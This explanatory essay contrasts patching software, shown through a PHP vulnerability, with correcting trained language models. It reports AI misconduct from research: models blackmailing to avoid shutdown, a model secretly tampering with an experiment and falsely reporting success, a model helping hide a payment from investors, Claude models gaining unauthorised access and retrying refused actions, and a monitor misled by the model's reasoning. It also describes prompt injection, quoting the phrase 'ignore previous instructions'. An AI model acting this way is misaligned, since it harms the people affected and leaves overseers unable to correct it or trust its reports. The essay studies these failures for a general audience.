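# Explaining to non-specialists why AI failures cannot simply be patched

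## Software patches, trained models and the belief that AI can be patched

A bug is a mistake in written code that makes a program misbehave. A patch changes specific code to remove an identified bug, and the program's makers can send the same patch to every copy in use. Most people have experienced this as users, when their phone installs an update, restarts, and no longer has the fault.

When a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude invents a court case or gives help it should have refused, engineers usually cannot look up what went wrong and correct it. The answers come from a model, a trained system whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Developers do change how models behave, but they use methods other than patching and can promise less about the result. People reasonably expect chatbots to be fixed like other software, because they arrive as apps and run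 on computers. The difference is awkward to explain to non-specialists because what they already know about software is true but doesn't apply to trained models.

### An ordinary patch, from report to release

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), every installation that served web requests was at risk, and an attacker might be able to run commands on the server without logging in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix at once, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The emergency was unusually large, but the repair followed the same steps as a repair to any small program.

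A patch starts with a report. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, an article from a Japanese technology site, traces the first warning of a serious PHP vulnerability to 2024, when a developer reviewing the findings of an outside security audit noticed signs of trouble in how PHP behaved when it ran out of memory. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and the possible repairs threatened to break existing programs, so the work stalled. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif reported an attack that grew from the same root cause. OpenAI independently pointed to that cause too, and the repair became the top priority.

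Next, somebody has to make the fault happen again on purpose. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months before the emergency, recommends running the reporter's attack code in an isolated environment, watching what it does, and turning it into a test that fails. Many maintainers accept a report only once they have such a test. @IT reports that for PHP2Shell, AI tools helped confirm the reports and reproduce the attacks, while people assessed them and decided on the repair.

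The next step is to find the faulty code, and a programmer can point to both flaws in it. When a script goes over its memory limit, PHP calls a function named longjmp(), which makes execution jump to another place in the program, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains. If the jump comes while PHP is still building a piece of data, the half-built data stays in memory, and the clean-up code that runs next treats it as complete. An attacker can trigger a jump at that point by submitting a form with a file of carefully calculated size, according to *php2shell* by OVHcloud, which hosts more than 6 million websites. The other flaw is in how a PHP process moves from one web request to the next. It doesn't clean up fully between them, so one visitor's request can pick up leftovers from the previous visitor's.

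According to OVHcloud, the official fix is nearly 3,000 lines long and reworks how PHP handles running out of memory. Even so, people can read those lines, compare the old version with the new one, and argue about each difference.

Engineers then test the repair. OVHcloud, for example, still offers PHP versions 5.3 to 7.3, for which the PHP project no longer writes fixes, so the company's engineers had to adapt the repair themselves. They ran the PHP project's automated tests for the relevant parts of the language and added new ones to check that whatever had worked before still worked. Colleagues then read each other's changes and found two defects that the tests had missed, one of which could have garbled certain data in a visitor's session. The engineers corrected both before release.

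The PHP project released four corrected versions a day earlier than planned because the flaws' reference numbers had begun to circulate online. Everyone who installed one got the same change, but many people did not install one. Tom's Hardware cites counts by Censys, a company that scans the internet, of about 45.7 million vulnerable installations at first and still around 29 million some time later. Many sites ran versions so old that the project had stopped supporting them. A working patch protects only the machines that have it, but even for the others the remedy is known and the remaining job is to install it.

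PHP's developers listed settings to change for people who could not update, but warned that these would not make an installation safe. Turning off the feature that tracks upload progress, for example, blocked the attack routes researchers had confirmed but not other variants. Hosting and security companies also put filters in front of their customers' sites. These filters inspect each incoming request and discard those that look like an attack, but leave the faulty code unchanged. They can block legitimate requests and miss attacks. OVHcloud at first set its filter to flag suspicious requests without blocking them, because the form field it looked for also appears on legitimate websites with a progress bar. *PHP2Shell*, a traffic study by Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, found that two of the patterns defenders were sharing as signs of the attack matched almost nothing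 but a different attack in the hour it measured.

With PHP, the filter was a stopgap until the patch arrived. AI developers also use filters, but often no patch is coming.

### How a language model is made

To make a language model, engineers first write a program. The program takes in text and does a long series of calculations, mostly multiplication and addition, to produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

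Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. At each position the training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes an error, usually

L = −ln *p*

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.7. If it gave only 0.01, the error is about 4.6. Calculus then shows, for each weight *w*, whether a slight increase in that weight would make the error larger or smaller, and how quickly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

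w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers choose the text, the size of the model and the step length, but nobody chooses the value of any weight or could say in advance what it should be.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce four more, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training makes the model behave like an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its answers, and set it tasks, such as programming problems, where a computer can check the result and reward success. Like pretraining, each of these methods adjusts the weights in small steps. The same weights already hold whatever the model learned about grammar, chemistry and French, and no separate set is reserved for behavior.

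After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and developers add two layers around them. One is the system prompt, a set of standing written instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message, such as "be concise" or "do not give legal advice". A developer can rewrite it in minutes, but the model processes it as text, together with everything the user types, and nothing in the arithmetic forces the output to comply. The other is the filter, a separate program or model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. It leaves the model unchanged, just as the filters in front of PHP websites leave the websites' code unchanged.

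Suppose a chatbot built this way invents a court case, and an engineer looks for the bug. The engineer can read all of the program that runs the model, which multiplies and adds as intended. The same lines run whether the chatbot cites a real case or invents one, so the fault cannot lie in any of them. The difference is in the input text and the path it took through the weights. The engineer can also open the weights, which are billions of decimal numbers. A great many of them helped produce each word of the invented case, and they also help produce correct answers about other things. None of them is a mistake in the way that a jump at the wrong moment is. Comparing two versions of the model, as OVHcloud's reviewers did with PHP, would not help much either. After ordinary retraining, the comparison would typically show a huge number of tiny differences, with nothing to mark which of them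 mattered.

AI products contain ordinary bugs. If an app shows one customer another customer's chat history, the cause is probably in ordinary code, and a patch will fix it. But most of the worry about AI is about the model's own answers and actions, which are harder to patch.

### Five beliefs that hold for software and fail for AI

Boyd Kane's essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (October 2025), written for technical readers, describes how sound knowledge of ordinary software misleads people about AI. Kane argues that forty years of insistence by the software industry have convinced the public that bugs can do serious harm, but also that people can fix them, even if the work is slow and expensive. People who apply this confidence to chatbots say, plausibly but wrongly, that some clever person can surely find the missing semicolon, that experts must each understand a part of the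 system even if no one understands the whole, and that the faults will be fixed over time, as they are in old software. Kane identifies five beliefs behind such remarks, all broadly true of ordinary programs, and argues that each is false of modern AI. The essay states some of the contrast too strongly, but the list is useful.

The most basic of the five is that faults lie in the code. This is true of ordinary software, and there is not much code to search. Kane estimates that hundreds of thousands of lines take up about 50 megabytes, the size of a small photo album. Bad behaviour in a model usually comes from the training data, which runs to thousands of gigabytes, and Kane attributes it to the combined effect of large parts of that data rather than to any single bad item. FineWeb, a popular training dataset, holds about 11.25 trillion words, which would take more than 85,000 years to read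 at 250 words a minute. So nobody, including the people who trained a model, knows everything it was trained on. Kane acknowledges two other apparent sources of trouble, the reward model (a model that scores answers during post-training) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will process), but traces both back to data.

People also believe that experts can find a fault by reading carefully. They can, but they sometimes miss one for years. The flaws underlying PHP2Shell had sat in openly published code for decades, and researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted by Help Net Security, thought that proving them exploitable was close to the limit of what human researchers could do without AI. Once somebody had found the fault, though, anyone with the training could follow the explanation from the memory limit to the jump to the half-built data, and check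 each step.

Kane argues that no such explanation is available for a model. If a model makes a logical error, nobody can trace it to a particular portion of the training data, and Kane says researchers seldom even try. They retrain with extra data to counteract the behaviour, or start again with a cleaner dataset. Developers have also noticed that training on mathematical proofs and programming tasks seems to improve reasoning, so they add more of both. In a footnote, Kane credits Anthropic, the company behind Claude, with very good work on why models produce their outputs, but says the resulting understanding has significant gaps.

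Another belief is that a fixed fault stays fixed. In software, developers secure this with a test that fails if the fault returns. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to write the test before the repair and to keep it, so that "the bug can never quietly come back". Kane also assumes that a fixed bug stays fixed, while allowing that another bug may cause similar problems. This happened to PHP in November 2026. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reported that the project had to release another round of critical fixes less than a month after the emergency. *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*, a report from the Czech technology site Root.cz, said that one of the new flaws bypassed the October repair, and everyone who had updated in October had to update again. This flaw was in different code, which rewrote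 a visitor's session file in such a way that an interruption could leave a mixture of old and new data. The distinction may seem minor to a website owner, but it matters for the comparison with AI because each repair removed a specific, different flaw.

A developer who retrains a misbehaving model cannot make even the narrower claim. The tests show only that the behaviour no longer appears for the prompts the developer tried, and other prompts may still trigger it. A user may find one next week that produces the original behaviour, not just a similar one.

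The fourth belief Kane describes is that the same code does the same thing each time, which most people have never had reason to put into words. Kane concedes that this is still technically true of AI, since a model given exactly the same prompt will respond in exactly the same way. In practice, though, adding a question mark or leaving out the capital at the start of a sentence can change the answer. AI companies also vary the answers on purpose so that they seem less robotic. They can do this because the model produces probabilities, and the program around it can choose the next token partly at random. A customer who reports a bad answer may therefore be unable to reproduce it, and a developer learns less from a good answer than a programmer learns from a successful run.

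Ordinary software is not perfectly repeatable either. On an unpatched PHP server, the effect of one visitor's request could depend on what the previous visitor's request had left in memory. Kane admits in a footnote that the essay's generalizations about software mostly hold but fail for distributed systems (programs spread over many machines), for code that does several things at once, and where software is intertwined with human procedures. Programmers who work on such systems are likely to object to these generalizations, and they would be right. Even so, the PHP developers could identify the condition that triggered the fault and prevent it.

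The fifth belief is that software can be built to a specification. A client and a programmer agree on what a program must do, and the programmer writes code that does it. Kane thinks AI developers can meet narrow, testable specifications, such as speaking English or writing code, but do not know how to make a new model reach a chosen score on a particular test. Nor, in Kane's view, do they know how to guarantee something about all of its behaviour, such as that it will never tell a user to commit a crime. Developers do use post-training to shape particular kinds of conduct, so Kane's claim that even the best companies have basically one lever, marked "better", is too strong. But post-training does not guarantee that a model will never behave in a given way.

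Developers also do not know in advance everything a model will be able to do. Kane mentions models that were found after release to be good at working out where a photograph was taken, or at redrawing pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. These surprises were harmless, but the next one may not be. Kane concludes that a developer can show that a model is safe on a given set of tests or against a known threat, but not that it will behave safely for every possible prompt.

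### Why experts and novices talk past each other

The five beliefs matter to Kane because they lead experts and novices to misunderstand each other. Experts find the difference between programs and models so obvious that they never mention it. Novices do not know the difference exists, so they cannot ask about it or tell where their confusion comes from. When an expert warns of danger from AI, the listener reasonably thinks that someone will fix it. The expert feels that the argument isn't persuading the listener, who thinks it has an obvious flaw. Both may be reasoning well from unstated assumptions.

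Kane recommends first establishing a shared understanding that nobody can simply "patch the bug" if things go wrong, and only then arguing about how dangerous AI might become. Kane asks readers who already knew this to talk about it with family, non-technical friends or even a stranger in a coffee shop, and predicts that they will be surprised by how few people know it. Kane also asks experts to show more empathy in these conversations.

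That prediction is a guess. Kane would be surprised if a majority of people knew that modern AI is built differently from regular software, but offers no survey, interviews or other count, so opinion research would be needed to measure the gap. The essay also doesn't show that closing the gap would change anyone's view of the risks. Readers' comments give some reason for doubt on both points. One reader, who knew only very basic Python, accepted that the public knows bugs can do damage but thought that most people have almost no idea how computing works. If so, they may have no firm belief about patches to correct. Another thought the most common obstacle is a vaguer and stronger conviction that humans will always control the planet, whatever anyone builds. Someone with that conviction could accept all five of Kane's corrections without becoming more worried.

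## What happens when a developer tries to correct a model

A developer who learns that a model misbehaves can restore an earlier version, rewrite the system prompt, add a filter, train the model further or train a new one. These measures take anywhere from hours to months. Developers often combine them, using a quick one to limit the problem while they work on a slower one.

### Restoring an earlier version

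On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

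Rolling back to an earlier version is the closest thing AI developers have to a software fix. They keep the old weights in a file, and loading it undoes everything the update did, even if nobody understands what changed. This removes the good changes too. OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o was also meant to improve ChatGPT's use of memory and bring in fresher data. The old version also has its own faults. OpenAI described the restored model only as more balanced, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in GPT-4o for some time before the update. After the rollback, OpenAI still planned to change its training, system prompts and use of feedback to steer the model away from sycophancy.

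OpenAI reports that the update generally did well in its standard evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the favorable results. The engineers did not find one faulty change afterwards. They had combined several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the adjustments together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Harmless changes can also conflict in ordinary code, but a programmer can usually find the lines responsible.

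Developers also return to earlier versions of a model during training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers resumed training from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits. They also changed the training tasks, because the original ones could have taught it the same habits again.

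A developer can fix a fault by rolling a model back only if an earlier version doesn't have that fault. OpenAI had such a version, which was a few days old. A rollback can't fix a fault that every version shares, such as inventing court cases.

### Rewriting the instructions

OpenAI's quickest response in April 2025 was to change the system prompt, which took effect before the rollback began. Such a change can suppress a behavior without removing it from the model, as a more trivial fault shows. From late 2025, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When employees began testing a later model, GPT-5.5, in the company's coding tool Codex, they noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction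 to suppress it. The company also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer to keep the creatures. The command doesn't change the model's weights, so any goblins that return come from a habit the model still had while the instruction was in place.

Investigators did find a cause in this case, which suggests that people can sometimes explain a model's behaviour. At the time, ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The investigators compared the model's answers that mentioned creatures with its answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI thinks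 this happened partly because it used the model's own answers in later training.

The company removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it picked up the habit and needed the instruction. When PHP's developers found the cause of their fault, they could write a repair for copies already in use. OpenAI's discovery improved how it would train future models, but didn't change the weights it already had.

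### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Instructions to a model become much less dependable when somebody tries to defeat them by prompt injection. Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, the model may obey. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there. C wrote it after noticing that many security professionals thought prompt injection was a new form of a fault they already knew how to fix.

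That older fault is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds its commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, for example a surname in a search box. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the quotation mark ends the surname early and the database runs the rest as a command. Attackers have used this to copy or alter entire databases.

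The fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database handles commands and values differently, so it treats whatever arrives in the gap as a surname, even if it looks exactly like a command. Developers don't have to predict what attackers will type. Websites were slow to adopt the fix. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare on websites only when better defaults arrived after a decade of breaches. But each website that used parameterised queries throughout eliminated this kind of fault.

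Nobody knows how to do the same for a language model, because the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach it as one sequence of tokens, with no separate gap for the CV. Developers can mark which part is data, train the model to give priority to its real instructions, or try to detect attacks. All of these help, but C points out that they try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks. C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was, though this judgement is about current models and isn't proven for all possible ones.

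C advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. If a model reads emails from strangers, ordinary code around it should block it from using any tool that a stranger should not be allowed to use. An attacker may still fool the model but will gain less. If the remaining risk is still too high, C suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job.

### Adding a filter

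A developer can add a filter fairly quickly without changing the model. The crudest filters block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". C warns against relying on them, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Better filters are themselves trained models, which can recognise an attack in unfamiliar words but also make mistakes.

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. According to the test instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the internet open. Testers normally switch the filters off for such tests because the filters would block the work being tested. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic examined three of the incidents closely and checked what the filters would have done.

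The filter that guards one of Anthropic's public models against misuse in cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents. It reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, before any real system was at risk, probably because the test instructions described an attack exercise. A filter this sensitive also stops security professionals with good reasons to run such exercises. Anthropic's coding tool has a more permissive filter, which checks each action before the model takes it. This filter would have refused 66% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, 55% of those of Claude Opus 4.7, and only 7% of those of an unreleased research model. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a similar action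 another way.

Anthropic also uses a model to read records after the event and flag suspicious behaviour to staff. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems around it were simulated. The same mistaken belief had led it to act badly. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

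By the end of August, about a month after disclosing the first incidents, Anthropic had built and installed a new filter that ends a test when a model tries to break out of it or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The September assessment found that this filter reliably catches the behaviour. The models still have the tendency, which appears wherever somebody runs them without the filter.

### Training the model further

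Further training changes the model's weights, so it can alter a tendency that instructions and filters only suppress. Developers do this fairly routinely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, each involving new post-training. But training one behaviour can change others. Both the flattery and the goblins came from post-training meant to improve something else.

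*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used further training against one well-known failure. In 2025 the company had reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, in tests set in a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Teaching Claude why*. The researchers ran many of their training experiments on a related model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested whether it would use blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime to reach its goal. On average across the three tests, it took the unethical option 22% of the time.

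The obvious remedy was to show the model how to behave in situations like those in the tests. The researchers generated a large number of such scenarios, kept about 10,000 examples (some 30 million tokens of text) in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed the answers in the examples. While generating the new answers, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI in the new examples still made the right choice, but it more often discussed its values and explained why the other choice would be wrong. Training on the best set of these examples cut the rate to about 3%, and training on about 85 million tokens of such examples cut it to about 1%.

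By those three tests, the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic also has an automated audit, in which one model tests another in a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues used it as a held-out test and report that training on near-copies of the blackmail test did not reduce misalignment in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such near-copies, shows the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

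Training adjusts a model's weights until it does well on the examples, but very different sets of weights can do equally well on them. One set might make the model less willing to harm people in pursuit of a goal, while another might make it good at recognising stories about an AI that is about to be shut down and giving the approved response. The two would get the same score on any test made of such stories, so the developer couldn't use that test to tell which one they had, and the two could act very differently elsewhere. Training on near-copies of the test also makes it less useful as a warning, because a low score is no longer good evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for that reason, but still consider it sensible when only a narrow problem needs fixing, such as one specific trick for getting round a model's safety training.

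### Training that carried over

The same researchers found training that did carry over. They wrote a dataset of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act with less human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can. The AI answers carefully and in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. None of these conversations put the AI in danger of being shut down or gave it anything to sabotage.

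Training on 3 million tokens of this advice cut the rate on the three tests to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among those compared on an older version of the wider audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate was 19%.

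The researchers attribute these results to a gap in the earlier training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, while the blackmail test had the model working alone with email and other tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

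Because fiction may have been part of the problem, the researchers trained models on stories about AIs behaving well, along with documents about the constitution. None of this material was aimed at the blackmail scenario, but in one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also produced a small improvement on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

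According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the test, but the models from Opus 4.5 onwards had not, so their scores are better evidence of a real change. Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out that Claude would still take harmful action on its own in situations they didn't test. They also don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

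*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides further evidence that retraining can work. The researchers had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying injected prompts. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, although the search for good methods took up to two days. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

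The agents got these results by improving the model's performance on several different tests for each failure at once. When they worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This agrees with what Anthropic found on blackmail. When a company announces that it has fixed a behaviour, a listener can therefore ask whether the model also improved on tests unlike the ones it was trained for. Even if it did, that shows only that the failure has become rarer. Chen and colleagues reduced all ten failures but did not claim to have eliminated any.

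### Training a new model

Retraining a model from scratch gives the developer the most freedom. Engineers can change the data, the rewards and the training tasks, and the new model need not inherit any particular habit of the old one. The process usually takes months and can introduce new faults. How well it corrects a known fault depends on whether the developer knows the cause.

Anthropic investigated the causes of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests and identified two problems in the models' behaviour. The models were reckless, meaning they were willing to cause harm to finish a task, and their reasoning was biased, meaning they tended to explain away evidence that the systems around them were real. The company searched its models' training for the source of the biased reasoning, which was worst in Mythos 5, but found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared during training, but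 they did not become more common as training went on. They probably would have if the training had been rewarding them.

The search did turn up a decision that Anthropic now regrets, which was to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks designed to teach it where to stop. In one such task, the assignment was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with these tasks, but staff suspected them of making the model lazy and found the version without them much more usable. The company's safety tests had shown only a small difference between the two. Later experiments suggested that the tasks had not been the main cause of the laziness, and that leaving them out had probably made Mythos 5 worse. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with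 a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

To see whether later models had improved, researchers built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. For two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figures were 31% and 33%. Part of this improvement may have been accidental. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the later models, and it credits the decline to changes it made for other reasons.

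The figures don't measure how often such harm would happen in ordinary use, because the model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the task had no legitimate solution. Whenever the two later models did severe harm, they had also stated, correctly, that the situation was fake. Their harmful runs may therefore show less about how they would treat real systems, although Mythos 5 had also said that real systems were fake.

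Progress from one model to the next was also uneven. In the same simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 did severe harm in 21% of runs, and the newer Opus 4.8 did so in 39%. A prediction in early 2026 that each new release would be safer than the last would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5.

Newer models also fail in new ways. After the success on the blackmail test, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in simulated workplaces, using models from six developers. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant objects to an experiment its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in one of them it reported that the experiment had completed successfully. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide a payment from investors,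 and refused only when asked to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. The rates cannot be used to rank the companies, because the researchers were searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models. But the results do show that a perfect score on last year's test leaves much other behaviour unexamined.

Developers are also trying to improve how they train models. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. According to Anthropic, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or allowing cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. Errors in ordinary setup code had also let some training runs reward or penalise the model's private reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Engineers could patch errors like these in the training program,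 but a model that had already been trained would keep whatever it had learned.

### How much a clean test can prove

Whichever correction a developer chooses, the evidence that it worked is mostly a set of tests. Suppose that after a correction the model passes 10,000 tests in a row, and that each test is an independent sample of how people really use it. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes every test is

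(1 − p)^10,000

The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. Solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

If the failure rate were any higher, the developer would have had a more than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests without a failure, when that number is large.

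A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so one question a week from each would add up to a billion uses in two weeks. The true number of failures could be far lower, or zero, but the tests would not show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

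Small tests provide much weaker evidence. In the research assistant scenario, Lynch and colleagues found no secret tampering by ten of the models in 20 runs each. By the same calculation, any one of those models could still tamper in up to about 14% of runs.

Real incidents can be too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records. If such runs were spread randomly through the records, a sample of 10,000 would more likely than not contain none of them.

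The calculation also holds only if the tests are independent. Ten thousand variations on one blackmail story are closer to one test repeated many times, since a model that has learned to recognise the story will pass them all. The tests also have to resemble real use, which is harder to arrange. OpenAI had no release test for flattery before April 2025. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution. Passing other exercises, however many, would not have covered that case. Models can also notice that they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that its situation might be a test.

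Attackers deliberately choose inputs to make the model fail, and they can keep trying. If a model fails on 3 in 10,000 prompts, someone who sends 10,000 different prompts at random could expect to make it fail about three times. A skilled attacker would succeed more often.

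## How strongly the claim can be put

The claim that AI failures can't be patched may mean any of five things: nobody can make a given failure rarer, nobody can find its cause, nobody can prove it is gone, nobody can recall copies of a model that have already been released, or some failures would do irreversible harm before anyone could correct them. People often confuse them. The first is false, and the other four are true to different degrees. A communicator who defends all five is unlikely to persuade people who have watched a chatbot improve.

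### Five claims and the evidence for each

Developers regularly make failures rarer, as Anthropic did with blackmail, but they can't promise that an improvement will last into the next model. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its new models nice to work with and said upcoming releases would prioritize this.

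The claim about causes is true if it keeps the word "often". OpenAI found the source of its goblins, but Anthropic found no single source for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Even in the goblin case, OpenAI identified a mistake in training, not the weights that produced the habit. The claim also describes what researchers know now, so better tools could make it out of date.

The claim about proof has the best support, since tests that find no failures only put an upper limit on how often a model fails. But it applies to the model's tendencies, not to everything the model might cause. If the ordinary code around a model gives it no way to send money, the model can't send any, whatever it writes, and programmers can check that code in the usual way.

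Whether a developer can recall a model depends on how they released it. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone. Other companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can publish a better version later, but they can't make anyone use it or delete the old one. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from these open-weight models, and that thieves could steal the weights of models that haven't been published. Old copies of ordinary software such as PHP also stay in use, but a website's owner usually wants the patch, while someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards doesn't.

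The claim about irreversible harm is clearly true in a modest form. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Correcting it later would not help a patient who had already died after it missed their sepsis. Ordinary software can also do this kind of harm. The extreme form, that an AI could do harm from which humanity never recovers, is a prediction that no incident so far can confirm, and it needs a separate argument.

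### The argument from a single attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Its thesis, as Lawfare quotes it, is that if anyone builds such a system "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. That condition is easy to lose in retelling, but it limits the claim to AI built with present methods and present understanding.

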